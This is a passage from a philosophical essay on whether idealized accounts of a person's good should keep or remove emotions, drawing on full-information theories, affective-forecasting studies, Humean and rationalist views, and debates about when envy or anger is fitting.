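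On Railton's account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors in reasoning. The informed self advises the actual one. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, partly because it is familiar. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

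This separates the actual person's emotions from the informed person's, which Brandt's theory does not distinguish. Lonnie's homesickness is one of the facts his adviser considers. If milk were harmless, the comfort it would bring him might be a good reason to recommend it. Similarly, an informed Ana already knows why her brother sold the house, so she has no need to ask him. She may still want the actual Ana to ask, because hearing the explanation from him would make it easier for the actual Ana to forgive him.

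It is less clear what emotions the adviser would have. Knowledge alone does not guarantee that the informed self will care about the actual one. A reader commenting on the essay suggested that informed selves might decide that the original person is not really them, and choose whatever would make that person's life most amusing. Railton's theory works only if people keep caring about themselves as they become informed. This is plausible for most people most of the time, but it is an assumption about their emotional make-up.

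### Does knowing what a life is like require feeling it?

Brandt and Railton both require the information to be vivid. To be fully informed about a life, someone needs to know what it is like to live it, and much of that is emotional. People probably cannot fully grasp what grief is like without having grieved. On full-information accounts, then, repeated exposure to the facts removes some emotions, but vividness seems to require the informed person to have felt many emotions, including some that the actual person never has.

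Connie Rosati based an objection on this second point in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser has to empathize with them. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order the chocolate pie. Rosati thinks that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and what an adviser with new emotional capacities wants for them may not.

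One reply is to idealize the adviser less. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory in which the informed person knows everything she is *capable* of knowing. Rosati speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person has the available information and is free of emotional distress. This keeps the adviser recognizable, but it also means that a person's present emotional capacities limit how far idealization can go. The woman without empathy would learn only what she could already grasp about her friends' discomfort.

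In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu gives a different reply, which counts a person's ideals among their motivations. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder than she is, an adviser who understands kindness appeals to something she already cares about. This reply works for anyone who has such an ideal, but not for people who are content to lack empathy.

Others deny that the adviser has to feel anything. Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 dissertation, summarized by Gwern in *Against utilitarianism*, that an adviser could assess a life flawlessly from the outside by knowing truths about it. Tupa doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important way. Addiction provides some support for this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, commented on the essay about it that he would think heroin an excellent idea if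 he were addicted to it. He does not want an idealized version of himself to treat that overpowering motive as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather his current values judged the experience.

The example shows that an adviser should not adopt every desire that comes with an experience, but it less clearly supports doing without the experience. Someone who has never felt a craving may badly underestimate how hard it is to resist, and so give poor advice about whether to try heroin once. An adviser could remember the craving vividly without giving in to it. Tupa needs the stronger claim that truths about grief or love can replace any acquaintance with them, which is hard to believe of an adviser who has never felt anything similar.

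### Too many lives for one adviser

Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that if the adviser does have to experience the lives in question, no single person could do the job. He claimed that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone who moved to a hut after forty years at the centre of a large family would find out what a hermit's life is like for a person who misses a family, not what it is like for a hermit.

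Sobel considered avoiding this problem by having the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and regain all the memories at the end. He worried that the adviser may still be unable to judge the lives, because suddenly remembering a hermit's contentment is very different from being a contented hermit. He also worried that the process might drive the adviser mad. Requiring the adviser to remain sane may not help if anyone similar enough to the original person would go mad. Sobel also noted that a person's informed self at thirty may disagree with their informed self at sixty, with no obvious way to choose between them.

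In a 1995 paper, Don Loeb agreed with much of this and added that it could take lifetimes to learn enough. Brandt limits the adviser to information available today, but this would implausibly make a person's good depend on the science of their time.

Rosati's version of the argument is about character. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged. Appreciating either life fully requires being a certain sort of person. Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate both would need to be so changeable that no independent personality would be left to prefer one. Norlin objects that this does not demonstrate that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing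 problems.

Several replies accept an imperfect adviser. According to Gwern, Stephen Michael Campbell's thesis *Phenomenal Well-being* (2006) has the adviser compare lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate but inexact. We still compare ice creams even though our comparisons are rough. Some lives may also rank neither above nor below each other, in which case a theory that ranked them precisely would be mistaken.

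Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin avoid the single adviser. On the approach that Sobel attributes to them, we can work out how well a life goes from within it, by looking at how strong the person's desires are and how far the life satisfies them, so nobody has to hold two lives in mind at once. This approach preserves emotions because each life keeps its own. A possible drawback is that the obtuse person, who wants little from others and gets it, may score as highly as the sympathetic one. We would then have no other standpoint from which to judge which of them it would be better to be.

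Sobel's last objection is that the adviser, after experiencing so much perfection, may look at the actual person with pity or horror and conclude that someone so limited would be better off dead. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* compares this to how we might regard our own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The adviser's verdict would reflect the distance between the two lives, and might be quite wrong about how good the actual person's life is.

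Yudkowsky traces this reaction to *loss aversion*, the tendency for losses to hurt about twice as much as equal gains please. An adviser who treats their own exalted state as the starting point sees ordinary life as an enormous loss. Yudkowsky would have the adviser evaluate outcomes without that starting point, while still knowing how the actual person would feel about them. This seems right, but the adviser is already fully informed, so to get sensible advice the theorist also has to remove the influence of a particular emotional reaction.

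### Can people foresee their own feelings?

Whether an adviser needs to have felt an emotion is partly an empirical question. If calm people could accurately predict what they would feel in other circumstances, they would not need the experience. Psychologists call such predictions *affective forecasts*.

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure (a permanent post). The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But former assistant professors who had been refused tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had received it. The researchers' explanation is that people come to terms with disappointments by reinterpreting them, and don't foresee that they will. The tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's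 feelings is called the *impact bias*.

The size of the impact bias is disputed. Levine, Lench, Kaplan and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that many studies had asked mismatched questions. People predicted how they would feel *about* an event, but later reported how they felt in general, when they might have been thinking of something else. When the questions matched, people predicted intensity much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* that other studies had avoided this flaw and still found the bias. Levine and colleagues' criticism seems to weaken the case for a large bias in predictions of intensity. It has less bearing on whether people know how they will feel overall, which is often what they need to know when choosing between lives.

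Separate research concerns the *hot-cold empathy gap*, the difficulty calm people have imagining what they would want when aroused, and the reverse. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. The workers varied in whether they were hungry or had just eaten when they chose, and in whether they would be hungry when the snack arrived.

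| | Hungry when choosing | Just eaten when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Would be hungry when the snack came | 78% chose an unhealthy snack | 56% |
| Would have just eaten when the snack came | 42% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger, which would be irrelevant in a week, still shifted their choices by 16 to 22 percentage points. Those who had just eaten seem to have underestimated their future appetite, while hungry people seem to have imagined an appetite they would not have.

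Hunger differs greatly from grief, but there is similar evidence about social feelings. In *Empathy Gaps for Social Pain*, Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald (2011) had participants play a ball-tossing game in which the other players left some of them out. Those who had just been left out estimated that social rejection is more painful than the other participants did.

Having felt something in the past may not have the same effect. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) had people taking part in a plunge into icy water read about a man who had meant to take the plunge but backed out. Those who read the story a week after their own plunge had less compassion for him than those who read it beforehand. People who have got through an ordeal seem to remember that they managed it but forget how hard it was. An adviser who has lived through every life might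 be harsh for this reason.

Outsiders also misjudge lives that frighten them. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein, Baron and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their moods at random moments for a week. The two groups' moods were about equally good, though the healthy participants had imagined that life on dialysis would be far worse. Their reaction came partly from ignorance, so an adviser who knew how an ordinary life feels from the inside might view it with less horror and pity than Sobel feared.

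Together, these findings count against a judge who is merely calm, because people also project their calm onto others and onto their own future. The findings better support a judge who has access to the emotion while someone, not necessarily the judge, is feeling it. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and colleagues, 2009) reports a study in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man predicted this more accurately than women who had seen his photograph and profile.

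Ana could use the same method to find out what ten years without her brother would be like. She could ask people who are several years into a similar estrangement, and compare their answers with those of people who have ended one. Both groups could tell her how it feels more reliably than she could imagine it, whether she is furious or calm, but they couldn't tell her how much those feelings should count against what her brother did.

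## Could someone without emotions value anything?

Suppose Ana takes everything she has learned about estrangement to an adviser who understands all of it but has no emotions. To recommend anything, the adviser has to judge that loneliness is worse than company, or that an honest quarrel is better than a polite silence. Many philosophers think such rankings depend on emotions, but they mean different things by this. Some mean that emotions supply people's goals, and others that moral judgments consist of emotions, that values depend on human responses, or that nobody fully understands a value without feeling something. These claims rest on different premises, and not all of them would support keeping Ana's anger when her values are idealized.

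### Hume on where goals come from

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought reason can only work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and find out from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much to pay. If he didn't care about paying, the total would not move him to act. Likewise, someone who learns that one thing causes another will do nothing about it if they are indifferent to both.

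In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. Hume thought that every such chain of reasons must end in something that people want for its own sake, because of its agreement "with human sentiment and affection".

The argument assumes that reason only discovers truths, that truths about causes motivate people only if they already care about the cause or the effect, and that chains of reasons end. If these assumptions are right, a judge without feelings would know how to bring about any outcome but would not prefer one to another. Hume accepted the consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

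Hume's argument is a weaker case for keeping emotions than it seems. The judge needs some passions but no particular one, so the argument gives us no reason to keep Ana's anger. Hume's "passions" include calm ones, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, which he said "produce little emotion in the mind" and which people know mostly by their effects. He thought a person has strength of mind when the calm passions prevail over the violent ones. Someone who wanted to remove Ana's rage and leave a quiet concern for her family could quote him in support.

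Hume's modern followers usually speak of desires instead of passions, and a desire need not involve an emotion. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the first, people desire whatever they intentionally act to bring about. In the second, the thing they desire must also evoke a positive feeling in them under the right conditions. A man who visits a tiresome uncle purely out of duty desires to go only in the first sense. Hume's argument seems to require only desires in the first sense, since an adviser who has them already prefers some outcomes to others.

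But thin desires may not be enough for valuing. We would normally say that the dutiful nephew gives up his afternoon, which suggests that satisfying a thin desire does not by itself benefit the person who has it. Warren Quinn's "radio man" raises a further doubt. He turns on any radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy it or think any good will come of it. His disposition explains what he does but does not make it sensible.

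Quinn thought the radio man lacked a belief that his behaviour led to something good. The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks the man lacks feelings of desire. Mogensen argues that either the belief or the feelings would make the behaviour intelligible. If Smithies is right, thin desires would give Ana's adviser only something like a tic. If Quinn or Mogensen is right, an adviser without emotions could still act sensibly on beliefs about what is good, but we would need to know where those beliefs come from.

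### Can reason supply goals?

Rationalists think that values can come from reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* cites Samuel Clarke, an older contemporary of Hume, who held that moral standards are requirements of reason. In the best-known version, Kantians test a policy by asking whether one could will everybody to follow it. Someone who borrows money on a false promise relies on a trust that would disappear if everyone made false promises. We can see this problem without feeling anything for the lender. If the test works, Hume was wrong to think that reason only discovers truths about how to get what we already want.

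One might object that a person who wanted nothing would have no policies to test. Kantians can reply that anyone who makes choices must treat the capacity to choose as valuable, in other people as well as in themselves. If so, reason supplies at least one goal, a moral one. That goal would give Ana's brother a reason not to deceive her, but it is much harder to see how it could settle whether Ana should grieve or whom she should love.

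Suppose Ana believes that a fully rational and informed version of herself would want her to hear her brother out, but she has no desire to do so. Michael Smith, a contemporary rationalist, holds that Ana would be more coherent, and so more rational, if she acquired the desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, rationality can require a desire that no existing passion supports.

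That is a good answer to Hume's claim that reason can never oppose a passion, but it doesn't explain why the informed Ana wants the conversation. If she wants it because she loves her brother, her desire still depends on an emotion. If the desire comes from coherence alone, then coherence has to favour some goals over others, yet someone who cared only about their own finger could apparently be quite coherent. Smith's theory presupposes that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, but nobody has shown that they would do so regardless of the feelings they started with.

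### Are moral judgments made of emotions?

Even if reason can supply goals, moral judgments might still consist of emotions. A common argument is that people who judge an act wrong usually have some motivation to avoid it, so if beliefs alone do not motivate anyone, a moral judgment must be at least partly something other than a belief. But the other part could be a desire or a plan rather than an emotion. Simon Blackburn, for example, thinks that moral disapproval includes attitudes towards attitudes. Someone who disapproves of pollution wants not to pollute, and also dislikes it when other people lack that desire.

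Jesse Prinz argues that moral judgment requires emotions specifically. He uses "sentiment" for a disposition to feel several emotions about a kind of action, including anger and contempt when others do it and guilt when we do it ourselves. On his account, a moral judgment is the emotion that results when something activates a sentiment. Someone with a sentiment against stealing judges a theft wrong by getting angry about it. Prinz also holds that the anger represents the theft as something the person judging it is disposed to disapprove of, so moral truth is relative to that person.

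If Prinz is right, deleting all of Ana's emotional dispositions would leave her unable to make any moral judgment. Even if she were only calmed down, she would not be judging the sale of the house while she felt nothing about it, though she would remain ready to do so.

This is hard to accept, because people often seem to judge that something is wrong without feeling anything. Someone filling in a tax return may think that hiding income would be wrong and feel only bored. One could answer that the person still has a faint feeling. Hume thought that "a slight feeling of the imagination" was enough for praise or blame, and gave the example of a miser who warmly praises hard-working people but would not part with a shilling to help them. But if a feeling can be so faint that the person doesn't notice it, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against the theory.

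Shaun Nichols has a better answer. He thinks people learn rules and also have independent emotional reactions, such as distress at other people's suffering. They treat a rule as moral, rather than just a convention, when it forbids the kind of thing that already upsets them. They can then apply the rule without feeling anything on that occasion. Adam Smith similarly held that most moral judgments apply general rules, which people arrive at through their emotional responses to particular cases.

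This explains the tax return, but it requires giving up Prinz's claim that each judgment is an emotion. It also makes deletion look less drastic at first, since Ana might keep the rule against deceiving one's family after losing her emotions. Over time, though, the loss would probably affect her judgments. If Nichols is right, she might come to regard the rule as a convention, like a rule about which fork to use. She would also struggle with cases that her rules did not cover. Whether people with unusually weak emotions have these difficulties is a question for psychology.

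Allan Gibbard places emotions in the content of moral judgments instead. In his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, he argued that to think an act wrong is to think it rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent them. To think a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit it. As Mogensen points out, accepting a norm in this sense roughly means tending to follow it and being ready to defend it sincerely in discussion, which does not seem to require any emotion. Gibbard can therefore easily explain the bored taxpayer. He could even allow that a judge who never feels resentment might think Ana's resentment makes sense, much as a doctor with no appetite can tell when a patient ought to be hungry, though the judge would need some concept of resentment to think this.

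In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard changed his mind about which feelings matter, accepting an objection from Howard Nye. Nye had argued that guilt and blame concern what someone has already done, whereas people deciding what to do need a feeling about what they might do. On Gibbard's new account, to say that it is wrong to cut an article out of a library's journal is to say that one must feel obligated not to do it.

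It can make sense to feel obligated to do something but not to feel guilty afterwards for failing to do it. Gibbard imagines a parent who can save a group of people only by sacrificing their own daughter. He thinks the parent should perhaps feel obligated to make the sacrifice, but should not feel guilty afterwards for having saved her instead. The revision matters for idealization because resentment is one of the emotions that people most want to remove. Wrongness is partly about resentment on the 1990 account, but on the revised one a judge might give up resentment and keep a sense of obligation. Guilt would be harder to remove, since Nye describes feelings of obligation as a guilt-tinged aversion.

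Many consequentialists would reject both accounts. Hooker explains in *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action* that maximizing act-consequentialists call an act wrong if some alternative would have produced more value overall. Most of them think guilt and resentment are appropriate only when feeling them does the most good, so they can call an act wrong while thinking that nobody should resent it. Gibbard could reply that he does not use "warranted" to mean useful. Still, these consequentialists seem to understand "wrong" without thinking about which feelings anyone ought to have.

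There may be two kinds of moral thought. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen separates moral judgments, which he regards as beliefs, from moral appearances, which are usually emotional. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to reveal the hiding place of Jim, who has escaped from slavery. But telling strikes him as wrong, and he keeps the secret. If someone had idealized Huck by removing his feelings and keeping his beliefs, Huck would have lost the part of his mind that was right.

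### Would anything be valuable if nobody felt anything?

John McDowell and David Wiggins compare values with colours, since both seem to depend on human responses. But they think values differ from colours in that an admirable person *merits* admiration, whether or not people admire them. This means people can be mistaken about who is admirable, which a theory based on their actual reactions would struggle to explain. McDowell and Wiggins think we can understand admirability and admiration only in terms of each other, and they do not try to define value in terms of something more basic.

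Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call values *anthropocentric*, meaning that values depend on human sensibilities. It is hard to see how anything could be funny if nobody were ever amused, or outrageous if it did not outrage even those who cared about the victim. The argument depends on the assumptions that we cannot say what being funny is without mentioning amusement, and that talk of meriting amusement makes sense only if some creatures can be amused.

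In *Emotions as Value Enablers*, Teroni defends the view that nothing would be funny if there were no such thing as amusement, but that a joke's funniness still belongs entirely to the joke. He credits this view to Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen and Wlodek Rabinowicz. It responds to the worry that tying value to emotions puts the value in the wrong place, since people explain why a joke is funny by talking about the joke and not about their own laughter. A promise gives someone a reason to act only if nobody extracted it by force. The absence of force is not a further reason to keep the promise, but it *enables* the promise to be a reason. In the same way, a joke's timing and incongruity make it funny, and amusement enables them to do so.

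This argument has to be made separately for each value. It supports keeping amusement in an account of what is funny and grief in an account of what is sad. Teroni discusses only values with an obvious link to an emotion, and it is much less clear that fairness has one. Someone who wants to remove grief from judgments about how to divide an inheritance could therefore accept his whole argument.

It also matters whose emotions determine what is valuable. If jokes are funny because of what human beings in general are like, they will still be funny after Ana loses her sense of humour, though she will be a poor judge of them. But according to idealizing subjectivism, the idealized Ana's reactions are the standard for what is valuable for her, so deleting her amusement, love and grief changes that standard. Deletion is therefore a much bigger problem for an idealizing subjectivist than for someone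 who thinks that values depend on human responses generally.

Realists think that value explains which emotions are correct, not the other way around. Christine Tappolet thinks that admiration for a person is correct because the person is admirable. Sabine Roeser regards moral emotions as judgments through which people directly grasp moral facts, which she thinks do not depend on how anyone feels. On such views, losing emotions would be like losing eyesight. People would find it much harder to learn about mountains, but the mountains would still be there. If people had another way to learn about value, they could in principle manage without emotions.

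Hume challenged realists to say where in the facts the wrongness is. He argued that a young tree that outgrows and kills its parent stands in the same relation to it as Nero did to his mother Agrippina when he murdered her, yet we do not blame the tree. The obvious reply is that the relations differ because Nero knew what he was doing and the tree did not. Hume could insist that this is one more fact, and that a person still has to care about it. The realist will answer that a person may need to care in order to be moved, but that the murder was wrong whether or not they care.

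Realism is most convincing for serious wrongs. If everybody came to approve of slavery, we would think that people had become worse, not that slavery had become right. Those who tie value to human responses can say the same if they fix the standard to people's present feelings, but that choice looks as arbitrary as it did for Firth's normal observer. Realists also have to explain why human emotions would reliably track facts that do not depend on them. Their view is least attractive for humour, since a joke that no possible creature could find amusing doesn't seem funny. Perhaps only some values depend on emotions, in which case a general argument for or against removing emotions will fail.

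### Knowing that something is wrong and grasping it

Realists who treat emotions as detectors can still think that people without emotions would miss something. *How Emotions Grasp Value* (Kauppinen 2024) begins with a scene from *Les Misérables*. Jean, an embittered former convict, steals an orphan boy's only money shortly after a bishop has shown him great mercy. He knows that the theft is wrong but ignores this. Later, he lies awake weeping with guilt and sees the wrongness more clearly than ever, though he knew from the start that the boy was poor and that he had no excuse for robbing him.

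Kauppinen compares this with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white world. Mary knows from books that ripe tomatoes are red, but does not fully grasp what redness is until she sees it. Kauppinen assumes that if experience can reveal what a property is, then fully grasping the property requires the experience. He argues that values are such properties, because values by their nature guide what people do and feel, and emotions direct people in the same way. For instance, fear of an escaped gorilla directs someone to get away to be safe, and to treat the gorilla's strength and apparent intentions as nearly decisive reasons for doing so. Kauppinen concludes that only an emotional experience can fully show what it is for something to be valuable.

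This would count against removing any emotion that corresponds to a value the judge has to grasp. But the judge does not have to follow the emotion. Kauppinen takes his model from the Stoics, who accepted that even a sage turns pale when a building collapses. The sage has the frightening impression but refuses to accept it as true. Ana could feel her anger fully and still decline to cut her brother off.

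Kauppinen's argument does not show that a judge without feelings would judge wrongly. Jean had the right answer before he felt guilty, and Kauppinen thinks emotions contribute more to understanding than to justification. One benefit of fully grasping a wrong, he thinks, is that it keeps people from explaining it away. That would have helped Jean, but an adviser with nothing to gain would have little reason to explain a wrong away.

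A critic could also argue that an adviser with only a partial grasp of grief might still rank griefs correctly. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it from one with a thousand and one sides, yet geometers can prove things about both. But there are no proofs about how bad it is to lose a brother, so people usually have to rely on some acquaintance with the loss, whether their own or someone else's.

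### A rational agent who feels nothing

A cleaner test is to imagine an agent who has goals but no feelings. Mogensen's example is Artemis, who forms sensible beliefs about the world, makes reasonably accurate judgments about what is worth doing, and acts on them. Nobody has manipulated her into having her values. She never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. If we add that she is conscious, she is what David Chalmers calls a Vulcan, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*.

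Mogensen argues that nothing in this description implicitly requires emotion. Some philosophers think emotions are evaluative judgments, but their view doesn't imply that Artemis has emotions. They count only certain judgments as emotions, such as those about things that matter to us and that we can't control, and only when we make them in a special way, perhaps hastily or dogmatically. Artemis could reach the same conclusions without being hasty or dogmatic.

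Whether Artemis *values* anything is less clear. Valerie Tiberius thinks values consist partly of emotional dispositions, in which case Artemis has none. Dale Dorsey disagrees, citing the example of Stan, a successful city lawyer. Stan believes he would be better off in a small town near his family and friends, but he is so burnt out that he feels no enthusiasm for the idea. Dorsey thinks Stan values small-town life anyway.

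Mogensen replies that burnout may only be hiding Stan's disposition to enjoy that life, as packaging can stop a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. He then imagines a Stan who is not burnt out and loves the noise of the city. This Stan sincerely believes that a small town would be best for him, but whenever he visits one he is glum and can hardly get out of bed. Mogensen thinks this Stan is mistaken about what is good for him. That seems right, and it suggests that a person's judgment about their own good needs some support from what they are disposed to feel. But it does not settle what Stan values, because a person can value something that is bad for them.

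Bennett Helm offers an account of what Artemis might lack. According to Vierkant's 2005 review of *Emotional Reason*, Helm distinguishes having a goal from caring about something. For example, a dog that wants to go outside for the fresh air cares about getting there. Helm thinks that things come to matter through a whole pattern of emotions, and that a single emotion can be mistaken if it does not respond to what the pattern makes important. Ana's love for her brother fits this account well, since it includes worry and relief as well as anger. Vierkant objects that Helm's corrections always happen to lead to a sensible result, although nothing in the theory prevents a pattern of emotions from being strange.

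Suppose Artemis has spent years protecting a forest and it burns down. She can judge that this is a great loss, replant the trees and work out how to prevent the next fire, which is much of what people do when they care about a forest. But she isn't sorry, and if she came to judge that a different project was better, she would leave the forest without regret. Some people will say that she valued the forest in her own way, and others that she only ranked it highly. They may partly be disagreeing about what the word "value" means.

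Whether anything can be good *for* Artemis matters more. Mogensen thinks nothing can, because he holds, like Railton, that a person's good must be able to engage them, and everything leaves Artemis cold. He nevertheless thinks that others can wrong her, and that it would be monstrous to kill any number of Vulcans to give a hamster a berry. His reason is that people owe respect to anyone who can govern their own life. The same respect makes it wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even for the sake of her health. If he is right, a person's goals can give others duties even when no feeling lies behind those goals, which counts in the rationalists' favour. But a duty not to interfere with Artemis's plans does not show that her plans are worth pursuing.

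Mogensen also stipulates that Artemis's judgments about value are reasonably accurate. Realists and Kantians can explain what makes them accurate. An idealizing subjectivist can't do this for an Ana without feelings, because on this view her good depends on what she would want once idealized, so there is no independent fact about it for her to get right. Without her love, she could rely only on thin desires or the requirements of coherence. This gives an idealizing subjectivist a strong reason not to turn Ana into Artemis, but little reason to keep her anger, since an Ana who had lost only that could still love her brother, worry about him and miss him.

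## If emotions help determine value, how can an emotion be mistaken?

Anyone who wants to keep emotions in an idealization must still be able to say that some of them are mistaken. But if things are valuable because of how people respond to them, it is not obvious how a response could be mistaken. On the crudest version of this view, an act is wrong for Mary if she would disapprove of it once she knew about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Mary could then be mistaken about right and wrong only by misjudging what she disapproves of, and better introspection seems unlikely to fix moral mistakes.

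Sentimentalists can avoid this result, as McDowell and Wiggins do, by tying a thing's value to the emotions it merits. In D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), the shameful is whatever makes shame fitting, so even a shameless man can have shameful traits. Sentimentalists must then explain when an emotion is fitting without relying on values independent of emotions.

### Envying a colleague

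D'Arms and Jacobson's main example is envy, which Kauppinen's *Fittingness and Idealization* illustrates with a colleague's promotion. Suppose Ben hoped to run his department, but the job went to his friend Clara. If Ben envies her, he sees her as having something desirable that he lacks, and he sees her in a bad light because of it. His envy is fitting if the job really is more desirable than what he has, but not if it means longer hours for the same pay, doing work he would hate.

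Ben's envy may also be unkind, because Clara wants to celebrate with him, and imprudent, because she will soon decide his salary. Neither fact makes the job less desirable, so neither affects whether his envy is fitting. The standard for fittingness comes from envy itself. We work out how someone who feels envy sees the situation, then check whether that view is accurate, much as we would check a belief.

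It can be hard to say how someone who feels a given emotion sees things, and D'Arms and Jacobson admit they have no general method for doing so. Envy of Clara will usually be unfitting if it involves seeing her as having done something wrong, but often fitting if it involves only finding her success painful by comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* notes that even philosophers who defend the emotions usually make an exception for envy, and that how good the criticisms of envy are depends on what one takes it to be.

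Kauppinen doubts that the method works for desires. When someone wants a thing, the only obvious way they see it is as good. A desire would then be fitting if its object were good, so a theory that tries to explain goodness in terms of fitting desires would be circular. This limitation matters because full-information accounts are mostly about desires.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

D'Arms and Jacobson call it a *moralistic fallacy* to infer that an emotion is unfitting from the fact that feeling it would be wrong. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, discusses two of their examples. A widow might have a duty not to grieve because her grief would harm her children, but her husband's death could still be a cause for sorrow. And a racist joke may be funny even if it is wrong to find it funny.

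A related difficulty is the *wrong-kind-of-reason problem*. Suppose a theory says that people are admirable if there is sufficient reason to admire them. Kauppinen imagines that someone could save a hundred dissidents by sincerely admiring Kim Jong-un. That would be an excellent reason to admire him, but it wouldn't make him admirable. The theory therefore has to say which reasons count. D'Arms and Jacobson count only those that bear on whether the emotion is accurate. The philosopher Mark Schroeder has instead suggested counting the reasons people have simply because they are admiring someone. Admiration moves people to emulate those they admire, and most people who admire someone have no reason to emulate a dictator.

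Yao argues that philosophers commit the moralistic fallacy much less often than D'Arms and Jacobson think. On Aristotle's view, part of courage is fearing the right things to the right degree. We may therefore infer that something isn't fearsome if a courageous person would not fear it, though the person's virtue is not the reason it isn't fearsome.

Facts about someone's character can also be evidence about whether their emotion is mistaken. Yao takes an example from Iris Murdoch, in which a woman despises her daughter-in-law as vulgar and noisy. She then tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Her reason is that a jealous person is likely to misjudge this young woman, not that contempt is forbidden.

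Yao seems right about these inferences, but D'Arms and Jacobson's warning still applies to anyone who argues that because Ana's anger is unkind, her brother did nothing wrong. Yao's most important claim is that no account of fittingness can be morally neutral. Whether death in battle merits fear, for example, depends on how bad it is to die and how good the cause is. Likewise, someone who calls Ana's grief unfitting is claiming that her loss is less bad than she feels it is, and has to argue for that.

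### What an idealization may remove

This suggests that when we idealize Ana, we may remove an emotion because it is unfitting, but not merely because it is unpleasant, immoral or inconvenient. If we removed her grief because it hurts, idealizing subjectivism might imply that her mother's death was no loss to her. But our only premise was that grief is painful, which is not evidence of how much she has lost.

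The rule doesn't require Ana to keep grieving for as long as grief would be fitting. If she has stopped sleeping, an informed adviser of the kind Railton describes could recommend that she put the photographs away and spend more time with friends, while agreeing that her loss is as bad as it feels. Her pain is a good reason to change what she feels now, but not to change the feelings we use to judge what matters to her.

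Removing a disposition to feel an emotion is also harder to justify than removing a single episode of it. If Ben envies Clara a job that isn't worth having, this envy is unfitting, but his envy of someone else's long holidays might be fitting. To remove his disposition to envy on grounds of fit, we would have to show that envy is never fitting, or that his is so unreliable that he would be better informed without it. Some philosophers have tried to show that anger is never fitting.

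### Is anger ever fitting?

The most common criticism of anger is that it makes things worse. In 1965 the writer James Baldwin argued at the Cambridge Union that the American dream had been built on the labour and lives of Black Americans. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, agreed that the situation was "dastardly" but warned that despair and bitterness would harm Black people themselves. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) grants for the sake of argument that anger usually has bad effects, but replies that this doesn't settle whether the anger is fitting. If an unfaithful lover says, "You shouldn't get angry, because it will just make me cheat more," the prediction may be true, but it doesn't show that the anger is unfitting.

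Srinivasan calls anger *apt*, or fitting, when the angry person knows of a genuine moral wrong, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about liking a meal would be disproportionate. Ana's anger at her brother's supposed greed is excusable but not apt, because he wasn't greedy. Her anger at his secrecy is probably apt. Her wish never to speak to him again seems out of proportion, unless hiding the sale was a much worse betrayal than it appears.

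It is less obvious why apt anger would be worth having if it did no good. Srinivasan compares it to appreciating beauty. Most people value this appreciation as well as the knowledge that something is beautiful. She imagines someone who always does the right thing but is unmoved by injustice. She thinks this person has done nothing wrong but is missing something. When apt anger would harm people, they have to choose between appreciating an injustice and improving their lives. Srinivasan calls having to make this choice *affective injustice*. She allows that giving up the anger may sometimes be best, but regards it as a sacrifice. Her comparison to beauty is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks only actions matter.

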